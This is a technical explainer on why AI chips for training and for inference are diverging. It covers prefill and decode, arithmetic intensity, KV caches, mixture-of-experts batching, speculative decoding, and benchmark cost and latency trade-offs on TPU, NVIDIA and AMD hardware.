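# Why AI chips for training and for inference are growing apart

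## What do training and inference ask of a chip?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good, which takes weeks on a very large number of chips. Inference uses the finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's replies. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and both run on accelerators, chips that specialise in that arithmetic. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

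For years companies trained and served their models on the same accelerators. When a maker offered an inference version, it was usually a reduced training system with fewer chips or a smaller chip. Two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), describe this history in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, and wrote in January that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. Google's earlier TPU v5e fits their description. *How to Think About TPUs*, in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, classes it as an inference chip, and it has one core and 16 GB of main memory, while the v5p of the same generation has two cores and 96 GB.

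In April 2026 Google announced one chip for training and another for inference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, Google had never before brought out two distinct TPU designs. The inference chip has more memory than the training chip, so it is hardly a cut-down copy. Other makers have split inference itself between two kinds of chip. NVIDIA said in August that its Groq 3 LPX system, which speeds up generating the reply while ordinary GPUs process the prompt, was in full production. In December Amazon presented a similar pairing. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* describes how the existing Trainium3 chip processes the prompt and a new chip, Trainium3SR, generates the answer.

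The separation is far from complete. At the launch, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, said in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both of the company's chips can run various workloads. In November, Google put its training silicon into another system meant mainly for secure inference. Amazon's next general chip, Trainium4, is again for both training and inference. Some of the new hardware is barely on the market. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* listed all of Google's new systems as "coming soon", and Amazon's pairing is in limited preview. Understanding why makers would want to split the jobs at all requires knowing what a chip does in each.

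### Tokens, weights and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Software cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 13B, an older model whose dimensions Meta published, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It turns each token into a list of 5,120 numbers and passes the lists through a stack of 40 layers. From the final list, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

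The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They form large matrices, and most of the work in a layer is multiplying the tokens' lists of numbers by these matrices. "13B" means the model has about 13 billion weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one token to another. For every token, the layer computes three new lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and the better the match, the more of the matching token's value it mixes in. In "from the roof of the cave hung a bat", this is how the list for "bat" can come to represent an animal and not a piece of sports equipment. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It holds most of the weights. In Llama 2 13B, it has 8.5 billion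 of the 13 billion, and attention has 4.2 billion, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*.

This difference matters for hardware. The feed-forward part needs only the weights, which are the same for every user. Attention also needs a record of the particular text so far, and that record grows with the text.

### One training step

Training repeats the same three steps a great many times, running a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update for each batch of text.

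In the forward pass, the batch goes through all the layers. The whole text already exists, so the model can predict the next token at every position at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from each position. Gschwind (2025), in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, attributes the success of transformers at least partly to this parallelism, because it keeps the hardware busy and so makes training affordable. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives a single measure of error, called the loss.

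The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. These quantities are the gradients. Suppose that in the forward pass a layer multiplied its input A by a weight matrix B to get C = AB, and write L for the loss. The backward pass then needs two products:

- ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), the gradient for the weights themselves;
- ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, which the calculation hands on to the layer before.

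Each product takes as much arithmetic as the original multiplication. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* therefore counts about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Training takes about six in total, while inference takes only the forward pass's two. The research institute Epoch AI also estimates that the backward pass usually takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, though the exact ratio depends on the network's depth and the batch size.

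The first formula also explains why training takes up so much memory. The gradient for B depends on A, the layer's input, so the system must keep A from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. Engineers call these intermediate results activations. How To Scale Your Model estimates that keeping every activation for a batch of four million tokens in a 64-layer model would take 84 terabytes. In practice, engineers keep a fraction of them and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but adds arithmetic.

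The update comes last. The system combines the gradients from the whole batch, then an algorithm called the optimizer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A large batch is spread across many chips, so they have to exchange gradients over the network at every step. The optimizer also needs memory for the running statistics it keeps on each weight. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that training a 13-billion-weight model takes roughly 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the optimizer and 2.5 TB for activations. Inference doesn't need the optimizer data or the stored activations, and one copy of the weights takes 26 GB.

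### One chat request

Inference uses only the forward pass, so its computation is a subset of training's. But during inference the reply does not exist yet, so the model cannot process the tenth token of an answer before it has produced the ninth.

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens and the reply will be 500 tokens long. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the model processes them together in one parallel pass, much as in training. This phase, called prefill, ends with a prediction from which the software picks the first token of the reply. In the next phase, decode, the software feeds each new token back into the model, which predicts the next one. Generating the remaining 499 tokens therefore takes 499 passes, each over a single token.

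Those decode passes can be so small only because the system computes each token's keys and values once and stores them for later passes. Without stored keys and values, it would have to run the entire sequence through the model again for each new token. In the example, that means processing 1,000 tokens, then 1,001, and so on up to 1,499, about 625,000 in all. Nearly all of this would be repetition, because attention in these models only reaches backwards, so adding a token leaves the keys and values of every earlier token unchanged.

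That store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. Prefill fills it with a key and a value for each prompt token in each layer. *InferScale* (2026), a paper on serving systems, explains that at each decode step the model computes the query, key and value of only the newest token, compares the query with all the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. The cache doesn't store old queries because the model never uses them again. With the cache, the model in the example processes 1,499 tokens instead of 625,000.

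The cache saves computation, but each conversation needs its own, it grows with every token, and the chip must read it back at each decode step. At each of these steps the chip must also read the weights again to produce one token per conversation, whereas in prefill one reading of the weights serves the whole prompt. Prefill therefore tends to be limited by arithmetic and decode by memory. Ma and Patterson treat prefill as similar to training for this reason, and decode as the phase that existing GPUs and TPUs handle inefficiently.

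Training and inference overlap. After pre-training a model on existing text, developers usually put it through post-training. In a common form of post-training, the model writes answers, and its weights are adjusted according to how those answers score. Writing the answers is inference, even though it happens during training. Google's engineers accordingly describe their inference chip as optimised for post-training as well as for serving users (Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

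### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator has four parts that matter here. Arithmetic units do the calculations, most of them in blocks that can only multiply matrices but do so extremely fast. SRAM, the memory on the processor die, is very fast to access but holds very little data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips beside the processor in the same package, and it holds most of the data, including the weights and usually the KV cache. Network links connect the accelerator to others.

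To multiply two matrices, a TPU copies pieces of them from HBM into SRAM, feeds the pieces to the matrix unit and writes the result back. It copies the next piece while the unit works on the current one. If HBM delivers data more slowly than the unit can use it, the unit sits idle while it waits, and a higher peak speed would not make the multiplication faster.

A chip's memories and links differ greatly in speed. On the TPUs that How To Scale Your Model describes, SRAM feeds the matrix unit about 22 times as fast as HBM does, and on the v5p a link to neighbouring chips has about a twenty-fifth of HBM's bandwidth. Keeping everything in SRAM would solve many problems, but SRAM is too small to hold everything. Even Google's new inference chip, which has an unusually large amount, has 384 MB of SRAM and 288 GB of HBM.

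A large model's weights do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so engineers divide them among several, which must exchange partial results during every pass. This is fairly new for inference. Ma and Patterson note that before large language models, inference in data centres usually ran on a single chip, while training needed a supercomputer whose network was designed more for moving large volumes of data than for keeping the delay of each message short. Decode sends small messages very often, so delay now matters more.

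A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many, called "experts" (256 in DeepSeek-V3), and sends each token through only a few of them. This allows a much larger model for a modest increase in arithmetic, but memory still has to hold every expert, and tokens have to travel between the chips that store the experts.

### Delay and throughput

Throughput, the number of tokens the whole system processes per second, matters most in training because it determines when the run will finish and how much it will cost. Response time matters in inference because a person or another program is waiting for the answer, whereas nobody waits for the result of an individual training step.

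Time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the reply. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, a guide to measuring inference, includes prefill, queueing and network time in this delay. Time per output token is the average gap between successive tokens. NVIDIA calculates it as the total response time minus the time to first token, divided by the number of output tokens minus one. Some measuring tools include the time to first token in the average, so published figures are not always comparable.

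*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) gives the example of a 10-millisecond gap between tokens, which means 100 tokens per second for one user. If the first token arrives after half a second, a reply of 501 tokens takes 5.5 seconds, 5 of which are decode. Reasoning models blur the distinction somewhat because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so the user may wait through thousands of decode steps before the first visible word.

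Throughput matters in inference too, since it largely determines the cost of each token. Handling more requests together generally raises throughput, up to the limit of the hardware, but slows each user's reply. The delay doesn't matter for work that can run overnight, such as summarising an archive.

Ma and Patterson name memory bandwidth and network delay as the main bottlenecks for ordinary decode, and they add memory capacity to that list for mixture-of-experts models and long texts. The table below compares decode with training and prefill, assuming a large model that spans many chips and serves users who are waiting for a response.

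| | Training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Very heavy: forward and backward passes over many tokens at once | Heavy: all prompt tokens at once | Light: one new token per conversation at each step |
| Memory bandwidth | Moderate: many tokens share each reading of the weights | Moderate, for the same reason | Very heavy: weights and KV cache read again at every step |
| Memory capacity | Very heavy: weights, gradients, optimizer data and activations | Moderate: weights and the prompt's KV cache | Heavy: weights and a growing KV cache for every open conversation |
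| Network | Heavy, mainly in volume: gradients and partial results | Moderate: partial results, and the KV cache if decode runs elsewhere | Heavy, mainly in delay: small, frequent messages |
| Latency | Unimportant for a single step | Important: largely sets time to first token | Important: sets time per output token |

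## Why is prefill limited by arithmetic and decode by memory?

A chip reads data from HBM while it calculates, so a step takes about as long as the slower of the two jobs. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models decode this way and adds only the time chips spend waiting for one another. Which job is slower depends on how much arithmetic the chip does with each byte it reads.

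### Operations per byte

The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition, but the chip needs to read each weight only once per step, however many tokens share the read. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte read, so for a step over B tokens it is

2B ÷ (bytes per weight).

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, which gives B FLOP per byte. An 8-bit weight gives 2B, and a 4-bit weight, at half a byte, gives 4B.

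A chip's break-even intensity is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Workloads that do fewer operations per byte than this are limited by memory bandwidth, and those that do more are limited by arithmetic. Engineers call this comparison the roofline model. Gupta and Mugazambi list 10.1 petaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic and 8,601 GB/s of bandwidth for TPU 8i, Google's inference chip of April 2026, or about 1,170 FLOP per byte. TPU 8t, the training chip, has 12.6 petaFLOPS and 6,528 GB/s, or about 1,930 FLOP per byte. With 4-bit weights, each weight read from memory must be used for roughly 290 tokens on TPU 8i and 480 on TPU 8t before arithmetic becomes the limit.

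Older NVIDIA chips have similar ratios. For 16-bit numbers, *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) calculates 156 FLOP per byte for the A100, and *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) calculates 295 for the H100.

| Chip | Number format | Peak speed (petaFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even (FLOP per byte) | Tokens that must share a read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
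| NVIDIA A100 | 16-bit | 0.312 | 2.0 | 156 | 156 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16-bit | 0.989 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| TPU 8i | 4-bit | 10.1 | 8.6 | 1,170 | 290 |
| TPU 8t | 4-bit | 12.6 | 6.5 | 1,930 | 480 |

Smaller number formats give limited help because they speed up the chip's arithmetic as well as shrinking the weights, so TPU 8i needs about as many tokens per read as the H100 did. Over the longer run, arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

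At 4 bits per weight, the 13-billion-weight model from the previous section occupies 6.5 GB, which TPU 8i can read in about 0.76 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.0026 milliseconds, so when the chip is decoding for a single user, its arithmetic units are busy for about a third of one percent of the step. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs the same 0.76 milliseconds of reading but 2.6 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the gap widens for longer prompts. These times assume peak speeds, which real programs don't reach, and leave out attention.

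### Why training behaves like prefill

A training step also passes many tokens through each weight matrix at once. When 1,000 copies of the model split a batch of four million tokens, each copy still processes 4,000 tokens per step, several times what any chip in the table needs to be limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

The backward pass does not change this, because its two matrix products use matrices of the same sizes as the forward product and so have about the same intensity. The optimizer's update does only a few operations on each number it reads, so it is an exception, but it happens only once per batch.

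For batches this large, the formula 2B ÷ (bytes per weight) somewhat overstates the intensity, because the chip also has to read each token's list of numbers and write the results. With thousands of tokens, this data is no longer small compared with the weights. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix of 16-bit numbers, intensity cannot exceed 2,560 FLOP per byte, which is still more than eight times the H100's break-even value.

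### Attention

All users share the same weights, so a batch can read them once for everyone. But each conversation has its own KV cache, so adding conversations increases cache reads in proportion to the arithmetic.

Zadouri and colleagues derive the arithmetic intensity of attention during decode from the work done on one cached element. The chip reads a 16-bit (two-byte) element of a key and uses it for one multiplication and one addition with the new token's query, or about 1 FLOP per byte at any batch size. In prefill, all the queries of a prompt can use the same keys while those keys are on the chip, so the intensity of attention grows with prompt length.

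Model designers can raise the decode value by making more queries share each key and value. A layer runs attention several times in parallel, in what engineers call heads, and each head has its own queries. With 16-bit numbers and a long text, the intensity depends on the design:

- In multi-head attention, the original form, every head has its own keys and values, and the intensity is about 1.
- In grouped-query attention, a group of g heads shares one set of keys and values, and the intensity is about g.
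- In multi-query attention, all h heads share one set, and the intensity is about h.
- In multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced, the cache holds one compressed list per token. All h heads use this list as both key and value, and the intensity is about 2h.

Measurements agree closely with the derivation. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) profiled attention on an H100 with Mistral-7B, in which four heads share each set of keys and values. Attention performed 3.95 FLOP per byte with 4 conversations and 3.96 with 258.

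As the batch grows, each read of the weights serves more users, but the chip still has to read a separate KV cache for each one. *HiKV* (2026) estimates that for Llama-3-8B with long texts, the KV cache accounts for about 20% of memory traffic with one conversation and over 90% with 64.

As the text gets longer, the intensity of the whole model therefore approaches that of its attention. For 8-bit numbers, Davies and colleagues calculate this limit as 32 FLOP per byte for Llama 3 405B, which uses grouped-query attention, and 512 for DeepSeek-V3, which uses MLA. At a batch size of 32, lengthening the text from about 1,000 to 128,000 tokens lowers Llama's overall intensity from 63 to 41 and raises DeepSeek's from 8 to 90.

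### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek-V3 starts so low because it is a mixture-of-experts model. If each token goes to k of a layer's E experts, then a batch of B tokens gives each expert an average of

B × k/E tokens.

Only the tokens sent to an expert share the reading of its weights. If a model sends each token to k of E experts, its batch must be E/k times as large as an ordinary model's to reach break-even. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so the factor is 32. This raises the break-even batch from 290 tokens to about 9,400 on TPU 8i, and from 480 to about 15,400 on TPU 8t. MegaScale-Infer gives a smaller example with 2 of 8 experts. A batch of 156 tokens would be just enough for an ordinary model on an A100, but here each expert gets 39 tokens and can use at most a quarter of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

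Batching a few conversations together gains almost nothing, because a second conversation will mostly use different experts from the first, and the chip has to read nearly twice as many expert weights. *FORGE* (2026) points out that in DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the same numbers of experts, even a batch of 32 gives each expert only one token on average.

In practice the requirement can be higher. *FORGE* timed single experts on an H100 with 8-bit numbers, where the simple rule predicts full use of the arithmetic units at about 300 tokens. The largest experts, including DeepSeek's, needed about 512 tokens to reach half use, which corresponds to a total batch of about 16,000. The smaller experts of Qwen3-30B needed about 4,096 tokens each. Tokens also spread unevenly across experts, and the whole batch has to wait for the busiest one. When Davies and colleagues simulated random routing in DeepSeek-V3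 with a batch of 64, the busiest expert received three times the average number of tokens.

Operators can build these batches by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling the tokens from all the conversations those chips serve, but the tokens must then cross the network in every layer. The problem is much smaller in training, where a batch of four million tokens gives each of DeepSeek-V3's experts an average of 125,000 tokens, before any division among copies.

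### What measurements show

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) shows that the share of peak arithmetic in use, divided by the share of peak bandwidth in use, always equals the work's intensity divided by the chip's break-even intensity. In its example, decode with 64 conversations on NVIDIA's H20, the intensity is about 11 and break-even is 74. Even software that uses 80% of the bandwidth can use only 12% of the arithmetic, so low arithmetic utilisation in decode is not a sign of bad software.

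In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran four models on an H100 and read the chip's internal counters. For weight matrices outside the experts, the arithmetic counter averaged 92% of peak in prefill. In decode with one to eight conversations, it averaged 7.9%, while memory ran at about 64% of its peak. Memory fell short of its peak partly because some matrices did not divide evenly among the chip's 132 processors, which left some processors idle.

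Even 7.9% overstates the useful arithmetic. The H100's 16-bit matrix instruction always processes 64 rows, one per token, and fills unused rows with zeros, which the counter also counts as work. In one case with a single conversation, the counter showed 6.9%, but the useful arithmetic was about 0.11% of peak.

The same problem affects a test that Siavashi and colleagues ran with 32 conversations, in which the counter for Qwen3-14B rose to 72%. They treat this as close to the point where arithmetic and memory balance, but useful arithmetic cannot have passed 15% of peak, because 32 tokens sharing 16-bit weights have an intensity of about 32 and the break-even value of their H100 version is 214. The counter shows how busy the chip looks, so the test is weak evidence that 32 conversations are enough to make decode arithmetic-limited.

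Changing the chip's clock speed is a more direct test, because a slower clock slows the arithmetic but not the memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that on an H200, a lower clock slows prefill's matrix multiplications, while decode's are limited by memory at any clock speed.

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast on an older chip, the A100. The intensity of the feed-forward part fell from about 95 FLOP per byte in prefill to about 8 in decode. Even 95 is below the A100's theoretical break-even of 156, so prefill in these tests was not strongly limited by arithmetic. The causes of processor stalls do support the usual account, though. During prefill's main matrix multiplications, about 37% of stalls came from busy arithmetic units. In decode this share fell to 3–4%, and waiting for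 memory became the main cause.

### Where the rule fails

Prefill is limited by arithmetic only if there are enough tokens to process. *LAPS* (She, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the transition at 150 to 512 tokens for models of 7 to 32 billion weights on A100, H100 and H200 chips. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 63% of first prompts had fewer than 256 tokens, as did 81% of later ones on average. Coding agents work with much longer texts, but a server that has kept the KV cache from the previous turn only needs to process the new tokens, which can be few. In an extreme case tested by Siavashi and colleagues, where almost the entire prompt was cached and at most 16 tokens per prompt were new, the arithmetic counter averaged 22.6%, much closer to decode than to ordinary prefill. But a server can process several short prompts together, so that it reads the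 weights once for all of them.

Decode with a very large batch can be limited by either arithmetic or memory. In the model of Davies and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 becomes limited by arithmetic when the batch is large and the texts are short, on all three of the DRAM-based chip designs they consider. This happens less with longer texts, and in models with less memory-efficient attention, the caches become the limit before arithmetic does. Recasens and colleagues saw the throughput of Mistral-7B level off as they enlarged the batch. With 258 conversations in the batch, attention used 92% of the H100's memory bandwidth but less than 6 of its 989 teraFLOPS, so a larger batch would have raised throughput little.

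Compressed attention is the clearest exception. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, so its attention has an intensity of about 256 with 16-bit numbers, just short of the H100's break-even point of 295. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek chose the number of heads for this reason, though that is a guess from the arithmetic. Many newer models can also use multi-token prediction, which proposes several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass. Several queries then share each reading of the cache, which takes MLA past break-even.

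Ni, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) studied this case in *NVFP4-MLA* and concluded that faster arithmetic now matters as much as a smaller cache. They moved both the cache and the attention arithmetic from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, and attention in DeepSeek-R1 ran up to 2.82 times as fast on NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. By their figures the cache shrank only about 1.6-fold, so reading less data cannot by itself explain the largest speedup. Faster arithmetic probably explains much of the rest, although they also improved how the software schedules the work.

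The same attention method can be limited by memory on one chip and by arithmetic on another. *GQLA* (2026) gives a break-even intensity of about 295 for the H800 and 31 for the H20-3e, which has far less arithmetic for its bandwidth. When a model generates one token at a time, the intensity of DeepSeek's compressed attention comes close to the break-even point on the H800 and is far above it on the H20-3e, where arithmetic limits even decode.

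## How does batch size trade response speed against cost?

An accelerator costs its operator about the same per hour whether it serves one user or hundreds. The chip reads the model's weights once per step for all the conversations in a batch, so a larger batch produces more tokens for the same money. A larger batch also makes every decode step longer, and since a user normally gets only one token per step, each response arrives more slowly.

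### The time of one decode step

For a batch of B conversations,

step time = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + communication delay,

memory time = (bytes of weights + B × bytes of KV cache per conversation) ÷ bandwidth.

Each user receives 1 ÷ (step time) tokens per second, and the system as a whole produces B ÷ (step time).

In this example, Llama 3 70B runs on a single TPU 8i, so there is no communication delay. At 4 bits each, the model's weights take up 35 GB. Each of its 80 layers has 8 shared sets of keys and values, and each key and each value consists of 128 numbers. With 8-bit numbers, each token adds 2 × 8 × 128 × 80 = 163,840 bytes to the cache, so a conversation of 4,096 tokens needs 0.67 GB of cache. At the chip's peak bandwidth of 8,601 GB/s, the formula gives the values below. The last row shows the largest batch that fits in the chip's 288 GB of memory.

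| Batch size | Data read per step (GB) | Step time (ms) | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per chip | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 4.1 | 241 | 241 | 100 |
| 32 | 56 | 6.6 | 152 | 4,870 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 207 | 24.0 | 42 | 10,600 | 2.3 |
| 377 | 288 | 33.5 | 30 | 11,300 | 2.1 |

Going from 1 to 32 conversations per batch makes tokens 20 times cheaper and slows each user by only 37%. Going from 32 to 256 roughly halves the cost again, but cuts each user's speed by almost three quarters. At 256, the caches account for 83% of the data read, and conversations can't share them. Even with unlimited memory capacity, throughput could not exceed memory bandwidth divided by the size of one conversation's cache, which here is about 12,800 tokens per second.

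The last row also shows a limit that applies to any model. A TPU 8i that reads its entire HBM for every token needs 33 milliseconds per step, which gives each user 30 tokens per second. If Google doubled the chip's capacity without increasing its bandwidth, the full chip could hold about 800 of these conversations, but each user would get only 15 tokens per second.

The value of those extra users depends on how much memory the weights leave free. In the example, doubling the capacity would raise maximum throughput by only 7%. The gain can be far larger for a model that nearly fills the memory, because almost all the added space goes to caches. InferenceX, a public benchmark from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, includes such a case. In May 2026, the firm's *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two NVIDIA systems on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model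 with 1.6 trillion weights. The GB300, which has more HBM, costs 20% more per hour, but its tokens were 2.31 times cheaper at 27 tokens per second per user, a slow speed at which batches are large and capacity matters most.

ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* reports that Google showed inference costs rising quickly as latency falls. Google increased both memory capacity and bandwidth. Its inference chip has eight stacks of HBM, while its smaller training chip has six.

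### When nobody is waiting

Training escapes this trade-off, since nobody waits for a single step and there are no per-conversation caches to reread.

An operator running inference offline can ignore the delay and fill the memory with conversations, but in the example this makes tokens only 5% cheaper than at a batch size of 256. The arithmetic would still take only about 5 of the 33 milliseconds, so the chip would remain limited by memory. Offline work can also wait until there are enough requests to fill every batch.

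The industry benchmark MLPerf Inference has an offline test in which all requests are available from the start. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports about 2.49 million tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 in this test, or roughly 8,600 per GPU if the run used all 288.

### Continuous batching

The table assumes that the batch is always full, which is hard to arrange because replies differ in length. Suppose a server starts four replies together, and they turn out to be 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens long. If it waits for the whole batch to finish, it runs 500 steps with four places each, and uses only 800 of the 2,000 places. A request that arrives just after the start waits for all 500 steps.

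With continuous batching, the software updates the batch after every step. It returns finished replies and frees their cache memory, then admits waiting requests, runs prefill on their prompts, and includes them in the next decode step. Conversations of different lengths can share a step because attention uses a separate cache for each one. Throughput rises because fewer batch slots are empty, and new users wait less.

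In the example, prefill for a new user's 10,000-token prompt takes about 140 milliseconds of arithmetic. If the chip processes the prompt all at once, every other user's next token is delayed by that much. Servers therefore often split a long prompt into chunks and process one chunk per step alongside the decode work. Smaller chunks shorten the delay for the other users but make the new user wait longer for the first token.

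Operators can also delay new requests to form fuller batches. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test on AMD chips in which the software postponed new prompts for up to 30 passes and used chunks of 65,536 tokens instead of 8,192. The slowest tenth of requests waited so much longer for their first token that the delay outweighed any gain in throughput.

### Speculative decoding

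Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. It gets more than one token out of each reading of the weights, even for a single user:

1. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, say four. Some large models have an extra component for this, which is the multi-token prediction mentioned in the previous section.
2. The large model processes the latest confirmed token and the four proposals in one pass, like a very short prompt. This gives its own prediction after each of the five.
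3. The software accepts the proposals in order until the first one that fails the check. It replaces that one with a token from the large model and discards the rest, along with their cache entries.
4. If all four pass, the large model's last prediction supplies a fifth token.

A pass therefore yields between one and five tokens. If the software always picks the most probable token, it accepts a proposed token when the two models agree. If it instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the large model's probability and q is the draft model's. After a rejection, it draws the replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). This rule gives the output exactly the same distribution as the large model's own, so the speedup does not reduce quality.

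If each proposal passes with probability a, independently of the others, then k proposals yield on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens per pass. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is 3.4 tokens. In the example, a single user would get about 810 tokens per second instead of 241, minus the time the draft model takes.

An operator can also use the gain from speculation to run a larger batch. At 256 conversations, each user would get about 140 tokens per second, close to the speed at a batch of 32 without speculation, and the chip would produce seven times as many tokens overall. But the chip processes five tokens per conversation in each step, including those it later rejects, so the arithmetic for the weights takes 18 of the step's 24 milliseconds even at peak speed. Increasing the batch size or proposal length further brings smaller and smaller gains. Speculation also helps mixture-of-experts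 models less at small batch sizes, because the proposed tokens mostly need different experts.

Losing speculative decoding can change which chip is faster. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, does not fit on a single server of NVIDIA B200 chips. Quilici and colleagues report that, until recently, a popular serving program could not combine speculative decoding with a common way of splitting such a model. The B200 therefore performed much worse than AMD's MI355X.

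### How fast could decode become?

Davies and colleagues used the step-time formula to look for the limits of decode on present and future hardware. Their model, LIMINAL, describes a chip by its arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and capacity, and the delay when chips combine their results. They applied it to Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, on systems built from five kinds of chip:

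| Memory design | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Capacity per chip |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 | 96 GB |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 GB |
| DRAM stacked in 3D | 30 | 36 GB |
| SRAM only | 117 | 512 MB |
| SRAM on a whole wafer | 2,250 | 11 GB |

With HBM3 and texts of about 4,000 tokens, a single user of Llama 3 405B gets 86 tokens per second from 8 chips, 290 from 32 and 776 from 128. Using 16 times as many chips makes the model only nine times as fast, because the chips also have to synchronise. LIMINAL assumes that they must combine results three times in each of the model's 126 layers, which takes 1.5 microseconds each time with 128 chips. That adds up to 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds each token takes.

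Synchronisation becomes the main limit once bandwidth grows. HBM4 has 4.5 times the bandwidth, but with the same delays the formula gives less than twice the speed. Even with infinite bandwidth, the model would stay below 1,800 tokens per second. For texts of 128,000 tokens, the study puts the three fastest memory designs at 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, compared with 743 for HBM3, even though the wafer has more than 500 times HBM3's bandwidth per chip. The study concludes that delays must fall to about a microsecond for such bandwidth to be useful. Reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter texts or methods that produce more tokens in parallel.

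LIMINAL also shows that an operator can make the first gains in efficiency by giving up little speed. For Llama 3 70B on 128 HBM3 chips, lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raises the tokens produced per watt almost 30-fold. The SRAM designs are efficient only at high speeds. At low speeds, they were nearly ten times less cost-effective than the DRAM designs for the same model.

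These speeds are upper bounds, since LIMINAL leaves out software overhead and assumes data always arrives on time. Compared with more detailed simulations of an unnamed chip, its speeds were too high by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. For one matrix operation on an H100, it predicted 146 microseconds, but the measured time was 736. The LIMINAL paper attributes much of that gap to inefficient software.

### Measured curves

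InferenceX measures the trade-off on real systems. Its AgentX test replays recorded sessions of coding agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a compiler. The table combines results from two SemiAnalysis sources, *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72*, which includes runs up to 14 October 2026, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T*, which provides the GB300 results. The GB300 results are interpolated between measured points. The costs are estimates for owning and running the hardware, not prices charged to users.

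| System | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens | Sessions at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 75 | 55,496 | $0.009 | not given |
| GB200 | 100 | 65,387 | $0.008 | not given |
| GB200 | 150 | 18,646 | $0.028 | not given |
| GB200 | 200 | 3,017 | $0.17 | not given |
| GB300 | 103 | 82,770 | $0.008 | about 415 |
| GB300 | 168 | 21,937 | $0.029 | about 80 |
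| GB300 | 234 | 6,029 | $0.11 | about 2 |

On the GB200, doubling each user's speed from 100 to 200 tokens per second makes tokens about 21 times as expensive. Throughput is lower at 75 tokens per second than at 100, but the two points come from different serving software. The lower figure cannot be a real limit, because a system that can serve users at 100 could also serve them at 75.

The throughput figures evidently include prompt tokens, most of which the system reads from a cache. Two sessions at 234 tokens per second each generate fewer than 500 tokens per second in total, yet the table lists 6,029 tokens per second for every GPU. The median request in these runs had 88,000 prompt tokens and 413 output tokens, according to Quilici and colleagues. The costs per token are therefore far below the cost of an output token, and they can be meaningfully compared only within one workload.

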